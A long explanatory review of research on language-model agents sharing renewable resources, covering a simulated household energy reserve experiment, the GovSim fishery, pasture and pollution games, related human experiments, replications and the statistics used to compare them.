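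Holding the reserve steady is worse for an agent acting alone. One household could do it while the other three took all they wanted, but it would have to cut its own use by the group's entire shortfall of 1.83 kilowatt-hours every night. That adds up to 44 kilowatt-hours over the run, well above the 28 it would lose if it let the reserve run dry. If the other three each give up 0.46 kilowatt-hours a night, a household that curtails nothing loses nothing in 24 rounds, because the reserve declines but still holds about 21 kilowatt-hours at the end. That household would lose energy only in a longer run.

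The harshest condition is therefore a social dilemma, at least over 24 rounds, even though an agent gives up little by holding back. The agents can't do this calculation because they don't know how long the run is. An agent that expected the run to continue for hundreds of rounds would have a much stronger reason to conserve, because it would lose 2.75 kilowatt-hours every night once the reserve was empty.

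### How the researchers measure depletion

Their main measure is the reserve gap, the average proportional shortfall of the reserve below its sustaining level. For a run of T rounds it is

reserve gap = (1/T) × Σ max(0, S* − S_night) / S*

where S_night is the level at the end of each round and S* is the sustaining level, half of the working capacity at that point. A round at or above the sustaining level counts as zero, and a round that ends with an empty reserve counts as 1. A high level early in the run can't make up for a low one later.

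The unrestrained group described above would have a reserve gap of about 0.58, and the restrained group a gap of zero. These figures give a sense of scale for the results at a ρ of 1.2. Different histories can produce the same gap. For example, the gap is 0.5 both for a reserve that stays at half its sustaining level throughout and for one that is healthy for 12 rounds and empty for 12.

The gap measures the state of the reserve, not the harm to the households. The researchers therefore report three further quantities, all in kilowatt-hours:

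- Fallback energy is the total that the four households bought from the grid during the run.
- Deep discharge adds up how far below the safe floor the reserve ended each night. The same missing energy counts again every night, so the total can far exceed the reserve's capacity.
- Capacity loss is the difference between the reserve's working capacity at the start and at the end. It is also a check on the reserve gap, because a worn reserve has a lower sustaining level and so an easier target to meet.

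The researchers keep these quantities separate because any combined score would need arbitrary weights. None of them includes curtailment. If four households responded to an empty reserve by each switching off 2.75 kilowatt-hours of use every night, they would record no fallback energy, although they would be giving up six times as much as restraint would have required.

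## How far the reserve fell, and why

The energy reserve held up unless the four households needed more than it could renew, in which case all three models drained it. The table gives the average reserve gap that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found over ten runs at low reasoning effort. A larger gap means a more depleted reserve.

| Condition | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty (ρ = 0.8) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
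| Threshold (ρ = 1.0) | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Scarcity (ρ = 1.1) | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Higher scarcity (ρ = 1.2) | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Fast renewal (ρ = 1.2) | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

At a ρ of 1.1, the average reserve first ended a round below its sustaining level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 1.2 this happened between rounds 5 and 7. By the end of the run, 28 of the 30 groups at 1.2 had emptied the reserve, and another had let it fall to half a kilowatt-hour or less. The remaining group ran on Gemini. The reserve ran out in round 14 on average for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT.

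Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the scarce conditions and the threshold. For each model, all ten runs at 1.1 had a larger gap than any run at 1.0. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 runs into two groups of ten, and only one puts the ten largest gaps in the 1.1 group, so chance would produce this result about 5 times in a million. The same complete separation appeared at 1.2 and under fast renewal. After correction for nine comparisons, the largest p-value is about 0.00005.

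Slow recovery can't be the whole explanation either, because the gaps were largest in the fast-renewal condition. Households there needed 2.7 kilowatt-hours a round more than peak renewal, compared with 1.83 in the main condition at 1.2, so the faster renewal didn't make up for their higher needs. More reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini.

### What the households lost

At the threshold, GPT and Grok groups bought about 1 kilowatt-hour or less from the grid over the whole run, and Gemini groups bought 6.5. At a ρ of 1.2, average purchases rose to 16.8 kilowatt-hours for GPT, 28.4 for Grok and 39.7 for Gemini. The reserve also lost between 4.9 and 7.2 of its original 60 kilowatt-hours of capacity.

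In every model, at least 93 percent of the grid purchases and 96 percent of the deep discharge occurred in the second half of the run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the behaviour self-defeating because the same agents that kept their own households well supplied at first ran short later.

Purchases understate the harm because they leave out the flexible demand that households switched off. Grok's reserve was typically empty from about round 14. Over the last ten nights, its four households were short of a combined 11 kilowatt-hours a night, or 110 in total, yet they bought only about 28 during the entire run. They must have covered most of the rest by switching off flexible demand. Grok's households bought less power than Gemini's but probably went without more, so their lower purchases don't mean that they fared better.

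Over the first 12 rounds at a ρ of 1.2, groups requested an average of 1.04 times peak renewal with GPT, 1.11 times with Grok and 1.48 times with Gemini. An agent can't request more than its household's shortfall. If all four agents store their whole surplus and curtail nothing, their requests total only 1.11 times peak renewal. Gemini's agents could exceed that only by putting some of their surplus into the reserve during the day and requesting it back at night.

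Gemini's figure works out to 13.6 kilowatt-hours a round, 3.4 more than a group that contributes nothing could request. Its agents must therefore have contributed at least 3.4 kilowatt-hours, of which about 3.2 reached the reserve. This puts their net draw at no more than 1.13 times peak renewal, and probably lower, since their reserve outlasted Grok's.

The wear on the reserve is consistent with this. Every kilowatt-hour that goes in or out adds wear. At the threshold, where no group ran the reserve low, Gemini's reserve lost 2.7 kilowatt-hours of capacity, compared with 1.5 for GPT's and 1.6 for Grok's.

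### What calculated users would have done

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks, using the same households and the same reserve, to find out whether the households could have avoided this and whether self-interested users would have wanted to. Both benchmarks count each kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and each curtailed kilowatt-hour as a loss of ½, with later losses discounted by γ. A full reserve has value only through the energy it supplies later.

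Each calculated user chooses three fractions at the start and never changes them: how much of its surplus to contribute, how much of its flexible demand to curtail, and how much of its remaining need to request. In the social-planner benchmark, one decision-maker sets the same fractions for all four households to minimise their combined loss. The calculation tries all 9,261 combinations of the fractions in steps of 0.05. The planner's reserve gap is zero in all four main conditions, even at a γ of 0.90, so the households could have kept the reserve healthy.

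The open-access benchmark is harder to compute, because each user's best choice depends on what the other three do. To compute it, the double oracle method starts with a few candidate policies and calculates how well each does against the others. It then looks for a mixture of candidates in which none does better than the rest, and searches the full range of fractions for a policy that would beat this mixture. If there is one, the method adds that policy to the candidates and repeats the process.

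The search stops when no deviation it finds would improve a user's result by more than about 5 percent, so the outcome is an approximate equilibrium. The search may have missed better deviations or other equilibria, and Sorger's examples show that different equilibria can have very different outcomes.

The resulting reserve gaps depend heavily on γ:

| Condition | γ = 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
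|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity (ρ = 1.1) | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Higher scarcity (ρ = 1.2) | 0.582 | 0.440 | 0.326 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fast renewal (ρ = 1.2) | 0.193 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the resource is plentiful or at the threshold, the gap is zero at every γ in the study. When it is scarce, a small change in the agents' patience changes the gap a lot, because the harm from overuse comes so late in the run.

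### Were the agents impatient?

In the benchmark calculation, self-interested users preserve the reserve at 0.95, but the models drained it. At both main scarcity levels, GPT's gap lies between the benchmark results for 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's is close to the result for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that, judged by what happened to the reserve, the groups behave like "impatient optimisers".

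They don't claim to have measured patience inside the models, and they say that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. The comparison has some support, since each model fits the same narrow range of γ at two different levels of scarcity.

Impatience does not easily explain the results in the fast-renewal condition. Calculated users conserve more there, presumably because spared energy grows back sooner, and even at 0.90 their gap is only 0.193. The models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717. With the patience that fits their other results, GPT's agents should have had a gap of no more than 0.045, but it was 0.630. Impatience could explain this only if the models gave much less weight to the future when the reserve grew faster. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report in an appendix that all three gaps exceed the benchmark,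 but they base their argument about patience on the two main scarcity levels.

Using 0.95 as the standard for sensible self-interest is also a problem, because the calculated users can't change their fractions. A user that curtails nothing at first can't start curtailing when the reserve runs out, so it has to buy the missing energy forever. The real agents could change their fractions, and Grok's agents evidently did.

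Suppose γ is 0.95 and the other three households take everything they need. By a rough calculation with the study's weights, a household that has to buy its missing energy once the reserve is empty suffers a discounted loss of about 27, measured from the start of the run. If it can curtail instead, it loses about half as much. Keeping the reserve healthy single-handedly would mean a loss of between 16 and 20. A household with fixed fractions would therefore do better to save the reserve alone, but one that can adapt would do better to let it run out. The benchmark's conservation at 0.95 may depend partly on the fixed fractions, which roughly double the loss from an empty reserve.

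### A rule with no foresight

A much simpler possible explanation, which involves no discounting, is that every agent follows the fixed rule of the unrestrained households described earlier: store all the surplus, curtail nothing, and request whatever the household still lacks. This rule uses no forecast and no assumption about what the other agents will do. The simulation below is a new calculation from the study's published equations, not a result that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report.

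At a ρ of 1.2 and without capacity wear, the reserve ends the first five rounds at 38.2, 35.7, 33.5, 31.5 and 29.7 kilowatt-hours. By the fifth round, the reserve is below its sustaining level. It ends round 14 at 0.5 kilowatt-hours, which is effectively empty by the study's definition, and is completely empty from round 15.

This run has a reserve gap of 0.576, and its early requests average 1.11 times peak renewal. Both figures match those reported for Grok, whose reserve first ran out in round 14.3 on average. A habit of meeting each night's need therefore fits Grok's results at least as well as impatience does.

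With capacity wear included, the comparison extends to every condition:

| Condition | Simple rule | Grok | Open access, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty (ρ = 0.8) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Threshold (ρ = 1.0) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Scarcity (ρ = 1.1) | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Higher scarcity (ρ = 1.2) | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.582 |
| Fast renewal (ρ = 1.2) | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.193 |

At both main scarcity levels, the simple rule and the impatient users (γ = 0.90) produce the same gap to three decimal places, most likely because they behave the same way. These users contribute nothing, curtail nothing and request everything they lack, so we can't tell from Grok's resemblance to them whether it is impatient or acting out of habit. Under fast renewal, the rule and the impatient users differ, and Grok's result matches the rule. Grok could still be extremely impatient, because a user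 who cared far less about the future than these users do would presumably follow the rule too.

Grok's runs were also very similar. In two of the three scarce conditions, the standard deviation of its gap across ten runs was 0.001, as one would expect if its agents applied a fixed rule. GPT's and Gemini's gaps varied by around 0.1.

A slightly gentler rule comes close to GPT's results. GPT's early requests are about what four agents would make if each curtailed 0.15 kilowatt-hours a night and otherwise followed the rule. If they did so in every round, their gaps would be about 0.05 at a ρ of 1.1, 0.43 at 1.2 and 0.65 under fast renewal, compared with GPT's 0.132, 0.394 and 0.630. The estimate at 1.1 is rather low, but GPT's runs in that condition varied a lot. No value of γ in the benchmark comes anywhere near all three of GPT's gaps.

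The rule's one error is that it overestimates purchases. With an empty reserve, households that never curtail would buy about 112 kilowatt-hours at a ρ of 1.2, four times as much as Grok's did. Grok's agents apparently followed something like the rule while the reserve could supply them, then curtailed heavily when it no longer could. The reserve was already empty by then, so curtailing barely affected the reserve gap.

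### What the healthy reserves show

In the simulation, agents that follow the simple rule also preserve the reserve at a ρ of 0.8 and, for 24 rounds, at 1.0, even though they show no restraint. The reserve's survival in those conditions therefore need not indicate restraint. The arithmetic of renewal alone can produce the sharp change above 1.0, without any change in the agents' behavior.

At the threshold, the rule only just passes. Wear gradually lowers peak renewal below 11 kilowatt-hours, and the reserve ends round 24 at 29.6, just above the sustaining level, which has fallen to 29.2. The reserve would fall below that level in round 26, so a slightly longer run could have produced a small gap at 1.0 as well.

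The plentiful condition was meant to reveal any general tendency to take too much, but the cap on requests makes such a tendency hard to detect. Four agents that store their surplus can draw at most 11 kilowatt-hours a night, and the plentiful reserve can renew by up to 13.75, so they couldn't drain it this way however greedy they were. They could still have drained it by moving large amounts of energy in and out until some overflowed, and the condition does rule out that kind of mistake.

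### Four explanations for the depletion

Impatience and habit could explain why the reserve fell, but the agents may also have misjudged how it renews itself or expected the others to drain it.

The prompt's misleading description of renewal makes misjudgement easy, and the expected renewal shown to each agent gives little early warning. Under the simple rule, it stays between 8.5 and 9.2 kilowatt-hours for the first nine rounds, while the reserve falls from 38 to about 21.

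Language models can work out how much of a renewable resource to take when something leads them to think about it. Yuan and colleagues prompted five agents in GovSim's fishing game to consider whether their roles overlapped and whether they were competing for the same resource. The lake held 100 tons, and the remaining fish doubled each month up to that limit. No agent had proposed a quota, but each took 10 tons in the first month, leaving 50 to grow back to 100. One agent mentioned logistic growth and the best sustainable strategy in its reasoning. If the energy agents misjudged renewal, they may not have tried to work it out.

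Distrust could explain the fall in the reserve even if no agent made an error. An agent might understand renewal perfectly and value the future, yet see no point in leaving energy that the other three would take. As the calculation above suggests, draining the reserve can be the best response to others who drain it, even at a γ of 0.95. Four agents that reasoned this way would behave exactly like four agents that followed the simple rule.

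Habit, by contrast, means the model just answers the current question. The description is nearly the same each round, with slightly different numbers. "Request what is missing" is an obvious answer, and nothing in a single round shows that it is a bad one.

These explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody has yet run on the energy reserve. One such experiment would give a single household its own reserve, a quarter of the size, with a capacity of 15 kilowatt-hours and a starting level of 7.5. The household would still need 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night. The arithmetic would be the same as in the group, but any energy the household left in the reserve would remain its own.

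| Explanation | Alone with its own reserve | Shown where its plan leads | Assured that the others will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience (γ near 0.90) | Conserves | Little change | Takes all it needs |
| Misjudged renewal | Drains it | Conserves | Takes all it needs |
| Distrust | Conserves | Little change | Conserves |
| Habit | Drains it | Little change | Takes all it needs |

The prediction for impatience follows because a household alone with its reserve is in the same position as the social planner, who conserves even at 0.90. Impatience of that degree does damage only because the other households share the loss.

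A user has to be much more short-sighted than that to ruin a reserve it doesn't share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a user in a simulated fishery with logistic growth. It considers only the current period and always takes the most the simulation allows, 50 percent more than peak renewal, so the stock collapses even without rivals. If a lone household drained its reserve, extreme impatience, misjudged renewal or habit could therefore explain it. If the household conserved its reserve, all three would look unlikely as causes of the overdraw in the shared reserve, and the sharing would have to be the cause.

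### People and models in sole charge

Erling Moxnes ran this kind of control with people. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed their own copy of the same simulated fish stock, with exclusive rights and no competitors. They still built an average of 60 percent more fishing capacity than they should have, and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level. If they had shared the fishery, an observer could easily have blamed competition for the entire loss.

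The results were worse when the resource was already depleted. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had stripped most of the lichen. Their goal was to earn as much as possible over the long run. All of them allowed too many reindeer. On average they earned 29 percent of what they could have, and half earned less than 10 percent.

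Giving people exact figures for lichen regrowth at each level raised their average earnings from about 15 to 43 percent of the maximum, while explaining how lichen grows made no significant difference. The information the energy agents had was closer to that of the people who did badly. They had a misleading verbal description of renewal and a single figure for the current round.

Moxnes attributes most of the overgrazing to a static view of the resource, in which people don't consider how today's stock determines tomorrow's growth. Those who did better followed a crude rule of cutting the quota when the lichen declined, with a delay of about a year and a half. The energy agents couldn't follow even this rule, because they never saw the previous level of the reserve.

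*Challenges for sustainability* (Moxnes, 2023) describes a "wait and see" habit that people trust and reuse with little effort, and that depletes renewable resources. Grok's agents behaved in much the same way, beginning to curtail heavily only after the reserve was empty.

However, people managing a resource alone don't always take too much. Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, gave each of 121 people a stock with logistic growth and a hundred decisions to make. Most of the time, 42 kept the stock too low and the other 79 kept it too high. Participants who knew the exact stock and could preview the effect of each harvest achieved 87 percent of the possible total. Those with only a rough estimate of the stock and no information about growth achieved 40 percent, and nearly all of them harvested too little.

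The different starting levels may explain part of the contrast. These participants began with a full stock, where taking more at first speeds up regrowth. Hey and colleagues note that near the level of fastest growth, any further harvesting slows regrowth, so a constant harvest can make the stock decline faster and faster. The energy reserve started at exactly that level, so poor planning is more dangerous for the reserve than it was in the experiment.

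Language models have also managed a renewable resource alone. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in runs of 100 steps. The stock could hold at most 20 units and grew faster the more the model left. Both models did worse than they could have. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then harvest too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended up cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units from a full stock, although it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock.

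Claude overused a resource even without rivals, but GPT-4o mini did not, so each model has to be tested separately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models, which could see all their earlier actions, were partly copying them. The energy agents had no such record, so any habit they had must come from how the model responds to each new prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 only in groups of four, so nobody knows whether any of them would have drained a reserve of its own.

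## The GovSim fishery, pasture and pollution games

In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), agents can talk, see what the others took and remember earlier rounds, none of which the agents in the energy experiment could do. Piatti and colleagues built it in 2024 to find out whether groups of language models could sustain a shared resource for a year. Most of the models they tested used up the resource within two months.

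### Twelve months on the lake

In the fishery game, five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the software carries out all five decisions at once. If the agents want more fish than there are, the software hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, to agents that still want more. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the agents read only that they will fish for "many months".

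The pasture and pollution games have different settings but the same arithmetic. Shepherds send flocks to a common pasture, where each flock eats a hectare of grass a month and the remaining grass doubles. Factory owners share a river, where each pallet of widgets pollutes 1 percent of the water and the clean water doubles.

Because the stock doubles, the group can safely take half of it. Half of a full lake is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The other 50 tons grow back to 100, so the agents can repeat this all year and end with 120 tons each.

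If each agent instead takes 12 tons a month, the first harvest leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 remain, and they empty the lake. They average 32 tons each, so by taking 20 percent too much they lose almost three quarters of the year's catch.

The energy households at a ρ of 1.2 also needed 20 percent more than their reserve could renew, but by the simple rule described earlier they would take 14 rounds to empty it. The lake empties faster because any shortfall doubles every month. If one agent takes 12 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on, the lake starts the next five months 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tons short of full. By month six it holds 36 tons and the agents want 50, so a single excess of 2 tons is enough to empty it. With logistic growth, as in the energy reserve,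 a shortfall does less damage at first.

The lake also recovers quickly if the agents cut their catch. In the same example, they could refill it in the second month by catching a total of 46 tons instead of 50. That 4-ton cut is 0.8 tons each if they share it equally, which still leaves the agent that overfished 1.2 tons ahead. An agent can therefore gain by overfishing slightly if the others make up for it, as in the harvesting game that Willis and colleagues used. But an agent that took all the fish the other four left in the first month would get about 60 tons, half of what it could have caught in a year of restraint.

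### Several measures for one run

Piatti and colleagues report several measures because no single number describes a whole run. They took this approach from Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), whose *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* deals with agents that learn by trial and error. The GovSim measures are:

- Survival time, the number of months the resource lasts, and survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12.
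- Total gain, the amount an agent collects over the run, which is 120 if the group makes full use of the resource and shares it equally.
- Efficiency, the group's total harvest as a percentage of the 600 units it could have taken.
- Equality, which is 100 percent when every agent collects the same amount and is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Overuse, the percentage of individual harvests above a sustainable share, which is 10 units when the resource is full.

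A group can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learning programs that use no language play a version of the same fishery. Programs trained to maximise the group's total catch kept the fish stock from collapsing all year and caught 113 tons each on average. But some took much more than others, and 16 percent of all harvests were too large. When one program learned a single action for all five fishermen, each caught exactly 120 tons.

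### What the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues ran every model five times in each game. Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full year:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
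| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

The other 11 included GPT-3.5, the two smaller Claude 3 models and every Llama and Mistral model. Seven of these used up the resource in the first month of every run, leaving their agents with an average of 20 units each, a sixth of what they could have had. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these 2024 results don't show how current models behave.

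Age is a less likely explanation for the differences between the three games. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs but ruined the river in the first month of every run. GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run but never kept the pasture beyond the second month. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because the agents only have to think about fish, while a shepherd has to convert numbers of sheep into amounts of grass. That may be right for GPT-4-turbo, but Opus did better with the pasture than with the lake. The groups' successes therefore didn't come from a general willingness to cooperate across games.

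Survival can also come from excessive caution. GPT-4o's fishing groups caught only 71 tons per agent over the year, or just under 6 tons a month, when they could have taken 10. The rules given to every agent include a worked example in which five fishermen catch 30 tons in total, or 6 each. The groups may have just stayed close to that number. If so, their perfect survival rate in the fishery is weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

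### How much discussion helps

Discussion couldn't have saved most of the groups that failed. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* that the agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, and the groups that collapse early mostly do the damage in that harvest, typically by taking more than 70 percent of the fish. In effect, these agents made the same kind of decision as the energy agents, without hearing from the others, and chose much more poorly.

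Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of discussion by removing it for the four models that had survived more than 10 percent of their runs. Averaged across those models and the three games, the share of harvests above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points, from about 24 percent to about 45 percent.

The effect on survival was much less clear. Groups without discussion lasted about one month less on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.109). In the fishery, all four models lasted at least as long without discussion, and GPT-4o's groups survived every run even though nearly a third of their individual harvests were too large. But in the pollution game, GPT-4o's average survival fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. So agents that can't send messages don't necessarily ruin a shared resource, and some later researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, have looked for ways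 to do without messages.

When the agents talked, they mostly negotiated. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo categorize every utterance, and it classed 62 percent as attempts to persuade, reach agreement or object. In most of the rest, agents shared information. One of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 72. In one conversation, five agents had just caught a total of 49 tons when one proposed a joint limit of 40 tons to be safe, which would have wasted 10 tons of fish a month.

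Excuses and punishment together made up about 1 percent of what the agents said. People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal often rely on sanctions, as Ostrom and colleagues describe, but these agents rarely threatened one another. An agent that had taken more than its share usually avoided the subject.

### A newcomer who doesn't care

A group that has no way to punish might be easy to exploit. Piatti and colleagues tested this by letting four GPT-4o agents play for three months and then adding a fifth. They told the newcomer to make money, take risks and break rules if necessary, and not to care whether any fish were left in the future. It did not know what the group had already agreed.

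Across the three games, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, average gains fell from 66 units to 35, and equality fell from 94 to 72 percent. The drop in survival came entirely from the pasture and the river, where every group failed, usually around the time the newcomer arrived or soon afterwards. Every fishing group lasted the full year. In one fishing run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the other four brought it up.

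The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the instructions for the original four agents, describing each as a local who "cares about" the village. The ordinary game leaves this wording out. It could have made the four more restrained, or more willing to accommodate the newcomer, so the test may understate the harm a selfish agent would do to an ordinary group.

Visible catches clearly mattered in the run where the newcomer reformed, because the others could see who had overfished and raise it directly, which the energy households couldn't have done.

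### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

Piatti and colleagues suspected that groups failed because the models couldn't analyze the effects of their harvests. They gave each model four kinds of written problem, 150 of each, and compared its scores with how long its groups survived. The figures below are R² values, the share of the variation in survival time between models that a linear fit to the scores explains.

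| Problem | R² |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock if every agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Choose a harvest, with no discussion | 0.92 |
| Work out the largest safe harvest, given that all agents take the same | 0.76 |
| Work out the largest safe harvest with no information about what others take | 0.82 |

The last problem requires the model to make its own assumption about the other agents. Models that could do this tended to sustain their resource for longer, as did models that could predict the effect of a given harvest.

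These correlations are strong, but they don't establish that better forecasting causes longer survival. Large models did better than small ones at most tasks in 2024, so almost any test of ability would have correlated with survival to some extent. The highest correlation is the least informative because it is for choosing a harvest without discussion, which is exactly what an agent does in the first month of the game, and most groups that failed did so in that month.

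Two models could usually work out the safe limit but rarely chose a sustainable amount. In the fishery problems, Llama-3-70B found the largest safe catch every time when it could assume equal harvests, and 76 percent of the time when it had to make that assumption itself. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4 percent of the time, and groups of its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus solved virtually all the problems about the safe limit in the pollution game but chose a sustainable level of production 10 percent of the time.

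So these two models could work out the limit, but did so only when asked. When the researchers added a sentence to the agents' memory that stated the limit, Llama-3-70B's fishing groups survived every run. The energy agents may have had the same trouble.

### What held up in the replications

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery game with eight of the original models, using three runs each. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted all year, and the other six failed within two months, as before. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 did as well as GPT-4-turbo and caught 119 tons per agent, almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each, an equal share of all the fish.

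Later work has given less support to the original claim that only the largest and most powerful models succeed. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the advantage of larger models but also found that training for reasoning matters. Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate it) did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, reported that small recent models can sustain the resource, in particular DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters. In 2024, Llama-3-70B, with five times as many parameters, had failed in the first simulated month. The advantage of larger models probably came from other properties that smaller models have since gained.

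Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. In groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the groups survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, one run in three survived. Groups with a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents rarely lasted past the first month, because the stock was too depleted to recover by the time any agent could object.

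Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted a surprisingly short 3.7 months on average. This may be because one large catch lowers the amount that everyone can safely take afterward. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each, the second month opens with 80 tons, and the safe catch falls to 8 tons each. Agents that go back to 10 tons, the safe catch for a full lake, run out of fish in month four. The DeepSeek-V3 groups' lakes recovered, so those agents must have cut back to less than 10 tons each.

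### Same game, different words

Curvo and colleagues tested whether instructions in Japanese would make the agents more cooperative, since Japanese text might reflect a more collectivist culture. The agents did not become more cooperative. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one, while GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12.

Changing the story had a much bigger effect. In their "trash" game, the agents share a house that becomes unlivable if they don't take out enough rubbish, which takes each of them time and resources. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B and both Llama-3 models, all of which had failed at fishing, kept the house livable for the full year in every run. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishing game.

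Curvo and colleagues see this as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. But the agents may just be choosing large numbers without much thought. An answer of "20" helps to clean the house but would help to empty the lake. The two games may be mathematically equivalent, but they reward opposite mistakes, so success with the trash doesn't show that a model has understood either game.

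Small changes to the payoffs can matter as much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) put four agents in a similar game with a pool of $120 that doubles each round. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each survived all five runs, and o4-mini survived two. The success of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, suggests that newer models' abilities don't fully explain these results. In Borah's game, each agent also earns a quarter of whatever is left in the pool. An agent that takes one more $3 unit gains 1 point but loses 0.75 points from its share of the remainder, so it has little reason to take more, whereas in GovSim's fishery it would keep the whole gain.

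Much of this success disappeared when Borah replaced one of the four equal agents with a "king", who sees what the others took and may then take everything that is left. Groups using GPT-5 lasted 3.8 rounds on average and never reached the end, while groups using the older GPT-4o still survived every run. In the run that Borah plots, the GPT-4o king took relatively little until the last round.

### How the lake differs from the energy reserve

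GovSim and the energy experiment both put copies of one model in charge of a resource that renews itself, but they differ in nearly everything else:

| | GovSim fishery | Energy reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's goal | Highest long-run income | Keep its own household supplied |
| Most an agent can request | The whole lake | What its household lacks |
| What it knows of the others | Each agent's catch | Nothing |
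| Communication | Group chat after each harvest | None |
| Growth | Doubles, up to a cap | Logistic |
| Failure | Sudden and permanent | Gradual, and contributions can restart it |
| If the resource runs out | No more income | Costly grid energy, or curtailment |

Piatti and colleagues wrote their instructions so as not to push agents towards either cooperation or greed. The goal is still selfish, since each fisherman wants to "optimize his income in the long run". Because the goal is also long-term, an agent that empties the lake in January has failed at its task, and we don't need to guess its discount factor to say so. The energy agents' goal leaves more room to argue about how much they should have given up early on.

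A model that habitually asks for too much will show it immediately in GovSim's fishery, where it can request all 100 tons. The energy experiment caps requests, which can hide that habit whenever the reserve is plentiful, so good behaviour there doesn't predict that a model would pass the first month of GovSim.

Passing GovSim also doesn't predict good behaviour under scarcity, because the fishermen don't need any particular amount of fish. A group that limits itself to 50 tons a month still has everything it needs, while the households in the energy experiment have to go without something every night. Later versions are somewhat closer to the energy experiment. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives the lake logistic growth. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a version with self-governance, each of the five agents needs 7 units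 a round to stay in the game. The group's total need is 0.7 times what a full-sized lake can supply, but in the harshest setting the lake shrinks until the ratio of need to supply reaches 1.25, slightly above the highest ρ in the energy experiment.

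## Selfish and collective instructions in small and large groups

Agents can preserve a shared resource under a selfish instruction or deplete it under a cooperative one, depending largely on the model and the number of agents. The best evidence comes from Willis and colleagues, who varied the instruction and the group size separately. The energy experiment used one instruction and groups of four, and GovSim's selfish newcomer always joined four others.

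### Writing the strategy in advance

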